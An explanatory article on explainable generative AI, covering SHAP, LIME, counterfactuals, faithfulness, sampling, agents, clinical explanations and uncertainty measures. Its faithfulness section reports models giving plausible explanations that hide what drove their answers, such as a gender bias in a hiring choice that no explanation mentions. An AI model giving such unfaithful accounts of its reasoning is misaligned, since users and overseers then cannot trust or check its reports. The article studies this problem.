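# Explainable generative AI: how generated outputs are explained in high-stakes settings

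## What is explainable generative AI?

Explainable generative AI, or GenXAI, is the study of how to explain what generative models produce and why. A generative model is a neural network that outputs text, images or other content, whereas earlier systems mostly output a label or a score. Schneider (2024), in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, gave the field its short name and applied it to any technique that helps people understand a model's individual outputs or the model as a whole. The field is young, and a systematic review from the University of Jyväskylä, *Explainable Generative AI* (2026), which selected 63 of 261 articles, found fragmented approaches with no standard way to evaluate them.

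*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives several models a medical licensing exam question about a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice. Her blood pressure is 88/55 and her pulse is 55. In the emergency department she is alert and oriented, insists that she is fat, and refuses both intravenous fluid and hospital meals. Suppose a doctor gives these notes to a language model and asks for a long-term treatment plan. The model recommends cognitive-behavioural therapy, and the doctor wants to know why.

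"Why" can mean several things here. The doctor may be asking which facts in the notes mattered, and whether the draft would have changed if the pulse had been normal. Or the doctor may want to know the recommendation's source, which could be a treatment guideline the system looked up or training text that nobody can now identify. The doctor may also want the reasoning steps that lead from "refuses meals" to therapy rather than admission. An engineer investigating a bad draft would ask which computations in the network turned the notes into those words. An answer to one of these questions may not answer the others. For example, deleting the pulse from the notes and running the model again can help show whether the pulse affected the draft, but not whether a guideline cited in the draft exists.

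### How generative models produce text and images

A large language model (LLM) generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its input, called the prompt, contains the doctor's question, the patient's notes and any standing instructions that the hospital's software adds. The network converts each token into a list of numbers, adds information about the token's position, and passes the lists through many layers. Most LLMs are transformers, in which "attention" components mix information between tokens, so that the numbers for "refuses" depend on the nearby word "meals". The list of numbers at any point in this computation is called an activation. Someone with full access to the model can print every activation, but working out what the numbers represent is much harder.

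The last layer yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After the words "The patient should begin", it might give 60% to "cognitive", 25% to "in-patient", and scatter the rest. A random draw then selects among the likely candidates, as Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, explain to financial regulators. The software appends the selected token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until the draft is complete. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the probability of the whole answer is

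$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Given the same notes, a model can recommend therapy one day and admission the next. Each selected token becomes input for the next one, so an early random choice can affect the rest of the output.

The model learns these probabilities during training, which Schneider divides into up to three phases. It first learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of text. Developers then train it on instructions paired with the answers they want, and finally on judgements, mostly human, about which answers are better. A phrase in the treatment draft may therefore reflect raters' preferences as much as any medical text.

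Many systems also give the model documents to work from, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Beforehand, an encoder network turns each passage in, say, the hospital's guidelines into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. When the doctor asks a question, the system encodes it in the same way, finds the passages with the closest lists and adds them to the prompt with an instruction such as "Answer based on the following content". The LLM then samples tokens as before. A doctor can check the draft against a few retrieved passages far more easily than against the whole of the training data, which nobody could read. However, a passage can be in the prompt without having shaped the draft.

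Image generators often work by diffusion. During training, the developer's software takes a picture $x_0$ and adds a little random noise again and again. In the best-known version each step follows

$$q(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) = \mathcal{N}\big(x_t;\ \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1},\ \beta_t I\big)$$

which means that the picture fades slightly and takes on noise from a bell curve, with $\beta_t$ setting how much. After enough steps only noise remains. The network learns to undo the steps. To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise and applies the learned reversal repeatedly, while an encoded text prompt steers the result towards, for example, a chest X-ray with an enlarged heart. If the X-ray also shows a shadow on the left lung, the prompt may be responsible, or the training images, or simply the noise that the process happened to start from.

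### One loan decision, explained three ways

Most explanation methods predate generative AI. Classical explainable AI developed around models that output a class, a score or a forecast, and its standard example is a refused loan. Suppose a bank's credit model turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 a year.

One kind of answer gives each feature of the application a share of the difference between the model's prediction and a baseline. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed a method called SHAP, whose baseline is the model's average prediction when nothing is known about the applicant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this base value is a 60% chance of approval and the applicant's figure is 20%. Knowing only the income would lower the expected prediction to 40%, and knowing only the debts would lower it to 50%. Income then accounts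 for 20 points if it is considered first, but 30 if it is considered after the debts. SHAP averages each feature's contribution over all possible orders, which assigns 25 points to income and 15 to debts. These add up to the 40-point difference between the base value and the applicant's figure.

In general, for a model $f$ with a set $F$ of $M$ features,

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i, \qquad \phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[f_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f_x(S)\big]$$

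where $\phi_0$ is the base value and $f_x(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The formula comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee showed that no other additive split meets three conditions at once: the parts sum to the prediction, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature whose influence grows never sees its share shrink. The trouble is cost. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so software estimates the values from samples, often on the assumption that the features are independent of one another. Income and debt usually aren't.

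*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) had introduced LIME a year earlier. LIME produces a similar-looking list by a different method. It makes many altered copies of the application, runs the credit model on each, gives the most weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Formally, it looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises $\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$. The first term measures how badly $g$ mimics the credit model $f$ in the neighbourhood $\pi_x$ of this case, and the second penalises complexity. The output is a few features with weights. In the paper's medical example, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

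Such lists can expose a flawed model that scores well in testing. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it scored 94% on posts held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which was part of the message header and appeared almost only in the atheism examples. The researchers also acknowledged that a linear model may be unable to describe another model's behaviour faithfully where that behaviour is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained.

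*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explanations that can help a rejected loan applicant decide what to do next. A counterfactual explanation gives the values that led to a result and changed values that would have led to a different one, with everything else the same. For example, an applicant might be told that they were refused on an income of £30,000 but would have got the loan on £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible, but Wachter and colleagues thought that several counterfactuals may help the applicant more than the single smallest one, since some things are easier to change than others. The method doesn't require explaining the model's internal logic. A counterfactual describes what the model would output for a slightly different application and makes no claim about how the world works.

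The third way is to use a model that people can read. In a competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, an IBM team entered a model for home equity loans that consisted of two rules with three conditions each. It was right 72% of the time, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind, according to Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2021), in *AI Explainability 360*. FICO's evaluators gave data scientists the explanations without the predictions and asked them to work out what the model would output. They scored entries mostly on how accurate the data scientists were and partly on how fast, and the two-rule model came first. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, built a larger model for the same competition from readable subscales and reported that it was as accurate as other neural networks.

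Rudin (2018), a member of that second team, argued more generally in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that adding explanations to an opaque model is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that designers should build interpretable models from the start. The credit results support this for lending decisions, where using a readable model lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. It is hard to see how the advice could apply to a model that drafts treatment plans, because a set of six conditions can't generate text. The Jyväskylä review *Explainable Generative AI* lists generative models that are interpretable by design as an open research problem. Explanations of generated text therefore mostly have to come from a separate method or from the model's own further output, and either can describe the model incorrectly.

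### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to distinguish two properties of explanations that many papers had confused. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that led to the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. Other authors call faithfulness "fidelity" and plausibility "persuasiveness".

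In the cheerleader's case, Matton and colleagues collected 50 answers to the exam question from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, each with an explanation. They then had another LLM remove one fact at a time from the notes and asked Claude the question again. For each fact, they estimated how much removing it changed the distribution of answers and counted how often the explanations gave it as a reason.

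| Fact about the patient | Effect of removing it on the answers | Share of explanations giving it as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

Each effect is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Zero means that removing the fact changed nothing. The fact with the largest effect never appeared as a reason in the explanations. A doctor would probably find the explanations sensible, because a doctor would also mention low blood pressure and refused treatment. Faithfulness is defined here as the correlation between the two measures across all the facts in a question. For this question it was −0.27, with a 90% credible interval from −0.75 to 0.22, so the score is very uncertain.

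In a hiring example, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 which of two applicants was better qualified as a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited skills, character and age. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. None of the explanations in either version mentioned gender.

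For Jacovi and Goldberg, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation gives the model's actual reasons. The judge can't check this by reading the explanation more carefully, because anyone who could tell by inspection whether it matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. People's judgments of an explanation therefore measure its plausibility.

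An explanation can also improve people's decisions without reflecting how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore treats utility, or whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals, as a separate property.

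It would be a mistake to demand perfect faithfulness, because any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend asking how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, instead of passing or failing it. Another reason to ask this about LLMs is that training on human feedback may work against faithful explanations, as *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests. This conjecture is reasonable because raters see only the text of an explanation, not the computation behind it.

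### Explaining a generative model, and explaining with one

Generative AI can also be used to explain other AI systems, which is easy to confuse with GenXAI. For example, a bank could give its credit model's SHAP values to an LLM and have it write a letter explaining the decision to the applicant. The programme of *XAI Meets GenAI*, a Schloss Dagstuhl research seminar planned for February 2028, describes this as a move from explainable AI to explaining AI. Its organisers note that critics see classical XAI methods as mainly useful to developers, and they expect LLMs to allow explanations that suit the person asking. They also acknowledge that current LLM explanations tend to lack factual accuracy and consistency.

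The two uses require explanations to be faithful to different systems. The applicant's letter must be true of the credit model, and how the LLM chose its wording matters little. A bank can check the letter against the SHAP values, and the SHAP values against the credit model. The doctor's question was about the LLM itself. If the doctor asks that LLM to explain its draft, or reads its chain of thought (the intermediate text that many models write before an answer), the explanation comes from the same system it is meant to explain. The doctor has no separate figures to check it against unless someone runs an experiment like the one on the cheerleader's notes.

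## Why is a generated answer harder to explain than a classification?

The credit model in the loan example takes a fixed list of features and returns one number, and the same application always gets the same number. SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations all depend on this, because they work by changing the input and recording how the number moves. A generative model gives them no such number. Its output $y$ is a random draw from a distribution,

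$$y \sim p(y \mid x, c, w)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $c$ is the context (retrieved documents, tool results, earlier turns of a conversation) and $w$ stands for the decoding settings, which control how the software picks tokens from the model's probabilities. At a low "temperature", for example, it nearly always takes the likeliest token, and at a high one it takes unlikely tokens more often.

### A letter has many properties

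A yes/no loan decision carries one bit of information. Suppose the doctor's LLM writes a 200-token referral letter and picks each token from a vocabulary of 50,000. The letter can carry up to

$$200 \times \log_2 50{,}000 \approx 3{,}100 \text{ bits}$$

Schneider puts the output of classical classifiers at a few dozen bits at most, and that of generative models at thousands to millions.

The figure of 3,100 is an upper limit, which the letter would reach only if every token were equally likely at every step. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures how many next tokens are plausible in practice. Its "branching factor" is the number of equally likely options that would give the same average uncertainty per token. This was 1.28 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct on science exam questions. For another model, writing stories under more random settings, it fell from 4.05 to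 2.17 over instruction and preference training. A 200-token letter involves about 70 bits of choice at 1.28 options per token, and about 220 at 2.17. A deterministic credit model involves zero bits, since the application determines the answer.

People can ask just as many questions about the letter when the branching factor is low. It has a recommendation, a tone and a reading level, and it mentions some facts and omits others. The doctor may want to know why it recommends therapy, and the patient's mother may want to know why it sounds so cold. Someone has to choose which of these attributes an explanation covers, so Schneider adds "output scope" to the usual ways of sorting explanations. A focused explanation accounts for one attribute of the output, such as its tone, and a holistic one tries to account for all of them. Older taxonomies used "scope" only for the input side, to separate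 explanations of one case from explanations of the whole model.

SHAP and LIME can't start until someone has made this choice and turned it into a number. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, call a function that does this a "scalarizer". If the model's probabilities are available, they use the average log-probability of the original output under an altered prompt $x'$:

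$$S(x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x', y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Vital signs get a high score if removing them from the notes makes the original letter much less probable. When the model provides only text and no probabilities, explanation methods generate a new letter from the changed notes and measure how similar it is to the original. Neither score necessarily reflects what matters to the doctor. For example, a new letter that recommends admission instead of therapy, but otherwise repeats the original word for word, may count as nearly unchanged, although the recommendation is almost all the doctor would care about.

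Much early work avoided the problem of explaining a whole generated answer by explaining only its first token, according to *TextGenSHAP* (2023). For a referral letter that begins with "Dear", this would explain the greeting but not the rest of the letter.

### The same prompt can give different answers

In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) gave GPT-2, an early language model, the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times. A second model scored the sentiment of each story. Most were negative, but some were positive. A classical counterfactual explanation would be that removing "horrible" turns the output from negative to positive, but running the same prompt again could also do that. The researchers therefore compared average sentiment. Without "horrible", the average rose above zero, though the model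 still wrote many negative stories.

So "why this output?" becomes "why is this kind of output likely?" For the referral letter, let $s(y)$ be 1 if the letter recommends therapy and 0 if it doesn't. The quantity to explain is then

$$f(x, c, w) = \sum_{y} s(y)\, p(y \mid x, c, w)$$

which is the probability that a letter written from these notes recommends therapy. Matton and colleagues' experiment on the cheerleader's notes asked a question of this kind, since it compared distributions of answers and not single answers.

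An average isn't always the right summary of a model's outputs. Goethals and colleagues give the example of a prompt that produces toxic text 3 or 4% of the time. The developer wants to know what to change so that this almost never happens, and the average toxicity score is of little interest. In *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, Dehghani (2025) measures how far the whole distribution of outputs shifts when a word in the prompt changes.

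Random sampling also removes SHAP's guarantee that the parts add up to the total, as Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) proved in *llmSHAP*. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the notes contain two facts, A and B, and the score measures how close a new letter is to the original. The score is 0.2 with neither fact in the notes, 0.5 with A alone, 0.4 with B alone and 1.0 with both. SHAP gives A a share of 0.45 and B a share of 0.35, which add up to 0.8, the difference between the score with both facts and the score with neither. The calculation uses the score for A alone twice, adding it in A's share and subtracting it in B's, so it cancels out of the total. But if the software generates a new letter the second time, and that letter scores 0.6, B's share drops to 0.30 and the total to 0.75.

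Naudot and colleagues make the shares add up again by storing the first output for each combination of facts and reusing it. The stored letters are still random draws, so a second analysis could store different ones and divide the credit differently. Averaging many letters for each combination would help, but ten facts make 1,024 combinations, and ten letters for each means more than 10,000 runs of the model. SHAP also guarantees a share of zero for a fact that never changes the score, but this rarely applies in practice when every letter is a fresh draw, because even an irrelevant fact will usually seem to change the score a little.

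Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, point out that changing the random seed can change the whole explanation, because the model may generate a different token and the method then explains that token instead. They suggest explaining the probabilities of all the leading candidate tokens together.

How much this randomness matters depends on the model. When Yang and colleagues moved Llama-3-70B-Instruct from its default settings to the most random ones they tried, its exam score fell from 78.5% to 75.9%. The score of the version without instruction and preference training fell from 78.0% to 63.5%. A well-trained model may therefore answer an exam question in much the same way, and for similar reasons, on every run. A letter can vary more. Even 70 bits of choice allow more possible letters than anyone could read, although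 most of them may differ only in wording.

### Taking a word out of a sentence

Goethals and colleagues name four obstacles to using counterfactuals on generative systems. The output isn't a single discrete value, and it varies from run to run. Most counterfactual methods also treat the input as a set of features and ignore its order, which works for income and debts but not for "refuses meals because she is afraid of gaining weight". Finally, it is unclear what should replace a removed word. The software can leave nothing in its place, insert underscores to signal to the model that something is missing, or substitute a synonym, and each option tests something different.

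Substitution needs a rule for choosing the new word, but there is no settled rule for how different it may be from the original. Amara and colleagues take the unfinished sentence "My sister went to the park and saw a" and replace "park" first with "school" and then with "basement". Both are places, but a basement makes for a rather different story. Changing the number or position of the tokens can also alter the importance scores, apart from any effect on the model's answer.

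All of this also applies to a classifier that reads text, because it has the same sort of input. Generation adds the difficulty of longer inputs. A summariser may receive a document of many pages, and LIME by default runs the model on thousands of altered copies of its input. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that this can be prohibitively expensive when the user pays for every call to the model.

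### Conversations, tools and documents

Suppose the doctor asks for a draft, then asks for a shorter one, and the shorter one no longer warns about heart problems. The omission depends on the first draft's contents and the doctor's reaction to it, as well as on the second request. Schneider distinguishes explaining a single input and output from explaining an entire interaction, which can include questions about the user, such as why they gave up before the task was done.

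Many systems also act between messages. An agent is an LLM that works through a task in steps by calling tools such as a search engine or a booking system. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations of agents need to cover the trajectory, meaning the whole sequence of states, actions and observations. They first tested SHAP and LIME on classifiers that sorted job adverts into IT and non-IT. When they altered the text slightly, the ranking of important words stayed fairly stable for a simple linear model (rank correlation 0.86) and was less stable for a neural network (0.61).

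The researchers then examined 50 runs of an agent handling airline customers' requests. GPT-5 checked the log of each run against six rules, including one that the agent should keep consistent track of the state of the task. It found violations of that rule in 53% of the failed runs and 19% of the successful ones. These checks identified which rule was broken in a particular run. The researchers also applied SHAP to the six yes/no verdicts. SHAP ranked the rules by how strongly they predicted failure overall, but couldn't locate the mistake in any single run.

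That comparison is uneven because six verdicts per run contain no record of the individual steps, so no method could have found the faulty step from them. GPT-5 was also the only judge. But the argument about what needs explaining doesn't depend on the experiment. If an agent loses track of a booking halfway through, weighting the words in the customer's first message won't show where this happened.

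### What Schneider asks of an explanation

Schneider also lists closed models and varied users as difficulties. People who use a commercial system usually can't see its activations or training data, which rules out many methods, and sometimes they receive only text, without probabilities. This is a commercial obstacle more than a feature of generation, since a bank can keep its credit model secret too, and Goethals and colleagues ran their experiments on models that anyone can download. A chatbot's users range from schoolchildren to surgeons, a more varied group than the loan officers and applicants a credit model serves.

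These difficulties lead Schneider to eight requirements for explanations, each either new or much more important than before. The table groups them by the problem they address.

| Problem | Requirement | What the explanation should do |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent text can be false | Verifiability | Help the reader check the output |
| | Uncertainty | Convey how confident the model is |
| Outputs have too many properties, and readers differ | Interactivity and personalisation | Let readers ask about what matters to them |
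| | Dynamic explanations | Select what to explain case by case |
| Many companies, datasets and tools contribute to one answer | Lineage | Record who supplied the data and model, and which data led to the result |
| Explanations can themselves do damage | Security | Avoid helping attackers or opponents |
| | Cost | Limit expense and the leaking of valuable information |
| | Alignment criteria | Be helpful, honest and harmless |

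Some of these requirements conflict. In a study of price negotiations that Schneider describes, people asked an LLM what criteria it used for its decisions, then used the answer to get a better deal. A human negotiator might have withheld the criteria. Developers can also have a financial reason to withhold explanations, because competitors can train their own models on a system's outputs, and explanations make those outputs more valuable.

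Dynamic explanations carry a different risk. Schneider lets the designer choose what they maximise, and one suggested goal is to satisfy the reader. A system built for that goal could omit causes the reader would find disturbing, making the explanation more plausible but less faithful. For a referral letter, it would be safer for the system to select the facts with the largest measured effect.

Apart from scope, Schneider sorts explanation methods mainly by what they draw on (the model's design, its training objective, its training data or the prompt), how much access they need, and whether the model explains itself or something else explains it. Schneider also distinguishes cases by difficulty, citing an experiment in which GPT-3's explanations deteriorated on harder examples much more than people's did. The list of requirements and the taxonomy come from a narrative literature review, which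 did not test whether explanations that meet the requirements serve people better.

### What the Jyväskylä review found

The Jyväskylä review, *Explainable Generative AI*, gives a rough picture of research on this problem. It covers 63 articles selected from an April 2025 search, of which 18 are earlier reviews and 45 are primary studies. The earlier reviews all date from 2023 or later, and 27 of the primary studies appeared in 2024.

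Most of the primary studies used or adapted existing tools such as SHAP and LIME. Few developed new techniques for generative models, and those techniques worked only for particular applications. Evaluation was even weaker, with many studies reporting measures of the model's performance, such as accuracy, that don't assess the quality of the explanations. The reviewers list 13 studies containing techniques that nobody had evaluated. They couldn't combine the studies' results because the studies measured different things.

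They trace this fragmentation to a tension between three aims, which they arrange in an "explainability triangle". The first is to reveal how the system generates its outputs, including the sampling and any retrieval. The second is to give explanations that people can understand and act on. The third is faithfulness, which they call "evaluation fidelity". Pursuing one aim can make another harder to achieve, since a full account of the sampling would be useless to most patients. The reviewers offer the triangle as a way to organise the literature and haven't tested it on working systems.

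The review probably understates the field's progress. It excluded preprints, where much of the research on language models first appears, and its search terms required both "explainable AI" and "generative AI" or close variants, so it could easily have missed work published as "interpretability" or "attribution". It also contains a numerical error, because its counts of 43 techniques that suit AI in general and 28 specific to generative AI don't match the shares it gives for them, 53.3% and 46.7%.

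A doctor who has to sign a generated letter may reasonably ask where its third sentence came from, however many other letters the model could have written. The reviewers therefore go too far in concluding that explaining a generative system can't mean justifying a single output, and should mean accounting for the range of outputs the system might produce.

### How new is the problem?

One reason to doubt that generation is so different is that every step of it is a classification, with the 50,000 tokens of the vocabulary as the classes. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, accept this, and conclude that any attribution method built for classifiers can explain a single token. The trouble starts when the steps are put together. Suppose the notes contain "refuses meals", and the model first writes "malnutrition" and later "monitoring".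 Suppose also that "monitoring" owes 10% of its score directly to "refuses meals" and 70% to "malnutrition", which in turn owes 80% of its own score to "refuses meals". The full contribution of "refuses meals" is then

$$0.10 + 0.70 \times 0.80 = 0.66$$

The usual procedure explains each token separately, keeps only the direct links to the prompt and reports 10%.

Walker and Ewetz's method adds up the indirect paths as well, and it improved faithfulness scores by up to 40% on average in tests on small Llama and Qwen models. The method assumes that influence passes along in simple proportions, and it discards negative influence, so its explanation would leave out a phrase that made "monitoring" less likely. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes a similar method for models that process both images and text. The influence of the model's own earlier words therefore distinguishes generation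 from classical classification, although researchers can extend the classical methods to cover part of it.

Goethals and colleagues give the other reason for doubt. One can attach a classifier to the generator, so that one component writes the letter and the next decides whether it recommends therapy. The combined system takes in notes and returns a verdict, much like the credit model. Averaging the verdicts over many runs estimates $f$, which is an ordinary function of the input, so SHAP and counterfactuals apply to it. More runs reduce the error from random sampling, as far as the available compute allows. However, the classifier's mistakes become part of what the method explains. The explanation also covers only the property the classifier checks, so a letter could get a sound explanation for recommending therapy and still contain an invented drug dose.

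How much harder a generated answer is to explain depends on the model's task. One study in the Jyväskylä review used SHAP and LIME on a version of the language model Mistral that researchers had trained to detect online harassment. Because this generative model was used as a classifier, these classical methods suit it about as well as they suit any text classifier. When a model writes a referral letter, somebody has to choose which property of the letter to explain, and the explanation must trace influence through sentences that the model itself wrote. When an agent searches, books and revises over dozens of steps, even finding the step that needs explaining takes a detailed log, which a credit model doesn't need.

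## What does an explanation need to contain when the stakes are high?

The property of a generated letter that is worth explaining depends on who is asking and what they are about to do. A contextualised explanation is one that fits a particular case, reader, task and available action. Whoever writes one needs to know the reader's role, how much they already understand, the decision they face, the alternative they have in mind, how much time they have, and what they can do next. A surgeon with two minutes before an operation and a lawyer later preparing a complaint about it may need quite different explanations of the same output.

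Researchers have studied what an explanation should contain less than they have studied explanation techniques. In *On the importance of explanation content for explainable AI*, the call for a July 2026 HCI International workshop, the organisers complain that many papers compare types of explanation, such as counterfactuals and examples, without making clear where the content came from. It can then be unclear whether the content mattered to users.

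### How people explain things to each other

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain everyday events. Miller argued that most AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user.

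Miller's first finding is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, and Miller calls the other thing the foil. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) adds that the foil often goes unstated. Suppose a system advises a doctor to stop a patient's heart drug, and the doctor asks why. The doctor could mean "why stop it rather than continue?" or "why stop it rather than lower the dose?" The patient's heart failure may explain why the drug should be stopped rather than continued, but the second question needs a reason why even a small dose would be harmful. A refused loan has one obvious foil, an approved loan, but a treatment plan has as many foils as there are other plans, so the system has to ask the doctor which one they mean or guess.

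People rarely expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number, and certain biases influence their choice. Explanation is also social, because the explainer takes into account what the listener already believes. For example, a patient might need to be told what an irregular heartbeat is, but a cardiologist doesn't.

Miller's remaining finding is that people consider causes more helpful than probabilities in an explanation, although probabilities matter to whether the explanation is true. For example, "Most patients like this one stop the drug" is unsatisfying without a reason why they stop.

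All of this research is about how people explain things to each other and which explanations they accept, so it is better evidence about plausibility than about faithfulness.

### One recommendation, four readers

In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b the coded health records of patients in north-west England and asked it to find problems with their medicines. An experienced clinician reviewed its output for 277 patients. One was a 76-year-old woman with heart failure who took warfarin for atrial fibrillation, an irregular and often fast heartbeat, and had a recent prescription for verapamil. The model recommended stopping the verapamil immediately because doctors should avoid it in heart failure. The clinician objected that the verapamil was there to control her heart rate, so her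 doctor should first establish why she was taking it, then consider safer alternatives and talk to a specialist. This was the only one of the study's 178 failures that the clinician rated as potentially causing severe harm.

Suppose a hospital used this system. Below are explanations for four readers, with invented dates, version numbers and test results. The first is for the clinician who has to decide:

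> The advice is to stop verapamil because the record lists heart failure, which verapamil can make worse. This advice doesn't account for her atrial fibrillation, and verapamil may be controlling her heart rate. The record gives no reason for the prescription. The next step, before changing anything, is to ask the prescriber why she takes it and discuss alternatives with cardiology.

The patient needs something else:

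> A computer check of your records found that verapamil may not be safe for you, because you have heart failure. But verapamil may also be stopping your heart from beating too fast. Your doctor would like you to keep taking it for now, and will call you tomorrow after speaking to a heart specialist. If you feel faint or very short of breath, get medical help straight away.

The hospital's safety auditor wants to know whether this could happen again:

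> On 3 March, version 2.1 of the system advised stopping verapamil at once in a patient with heart failure and atrial fibrillation. It had access to coded records but no free-text notes. It gave this advice in seven of ten runs on the same record. The advice could have caused severe harm, and the doctor rejected it. The system recommended action before gathering enough information for 42 of the 277 patients in our last review.

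The developer has to fix it:

> The model advised stopping verapamil at once in 7 of 10 runs on the original record. It gave that advice in 0 of 10 runs without the heart failure entry, 7 of 10 without the atrial fibrillation entry, and 1 of 10 with "verapamil for rate control" added. The output format has fields for problems and interventions but none for questions.

The clinician's explanation depends on the developer's figures, even though the clinician could not do much with them during an appointment. The explanation's third sentence is true only because deleting the atrial fibrillation left the advice unchanged. If the hospital had instead prompted the model for an explanation, that explanation might well have mentioned atrial fibrillation, as a good doctor's would, and the clinician would have believed that the advice already allowed for it.

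The example also shows a weakness in choosing facts by their measured effect on the output, though this is otherwise a sensible safeguard. A list of the most influential facts would leave out atrial fibrillation because it had no effect. A clinician also needs to see the important facts that did not affect the output, and deciding which facts are important takes medical knowledge from outside the model.

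The patient can't check the advice against her record. She mostly needs to know whether to take the next tablet, and the other three explanations don't include that. The auditor needs more than one case to tell whether the fault is common, and can't investigate it without the version number, which is no use to the patient. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025), which draws on a pilot scheme run by the UK's medicines regulator, recommends that safety assurance for generative systems combine information about the whole model with a rationale for each output. The developer needs to know what to change, and the missing field for questions is a good candidate, since Normand and colleagues suggest that such systems should be able to request more information.

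The four texts differ in wording and in what they leave out, but their facts must agree. If the patient's letter gave a different reason from the clinician's note, at least one of them would be false.

### Two ways to state uncertainty

The clinician may also want to know how likely the advice is to be wrong. The simplest way to get an estimate is to ask the model for a number from 0 to 100, called its stated confidence. This number is also generated text, and it is not guaranteed to match how often the model is right.

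Another way is to run the model several times and see whether the answers agree in meaning. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) describes a version for diagnosis. A second model checks whether each of two diagnoses implies the other and, if so, puts them in the same group, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as one answer. The software then calculates the entropy of the groups, known as semantic entropy:

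$$SE = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Suppose the ten runs on the verapamil record produce seven answers to stop at once, two to ask a cardiologist and one to lower the dose. The entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers were the same and 2.30 if all ten were different. When the value exceeds a chosen threshold, the system sends the case for additional review.

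*Calibrated?* (2026) studies how mentions of a patient's sexual orientation or religion distort medical answers. It uses semantic entropy because earlier work found that measure the most consistently reliable for clinical questions. It also reshuffles the answer options on every run, so that a tendency to pick option A isn't mistaken for agreement between runs.

Agreement between runs can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on questions about common misconceptions, with five answers to each. A randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Models pick up popular mistakes in training and repeat them consistently. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* found that o1, DeepSeek-R1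 and other models were far more consistent than their accuracy justified. If all ten runs had advised stopping the verapamil, the advice would have been no safer, because every run lacked the same fact.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 90% confidence to 60 of its answers and gets 48 of them right, which is 80%. It gives 60% confidence to the other 40 and gets 26 right, which is 65%. Weighting the two gaps by the number of answers gives the expected calibration error, or ECE:

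$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{60}{100}\,|0.80 - 0.90| + \tfrac{40}{100}\,|0.65 - 0.60| = 0.08$$

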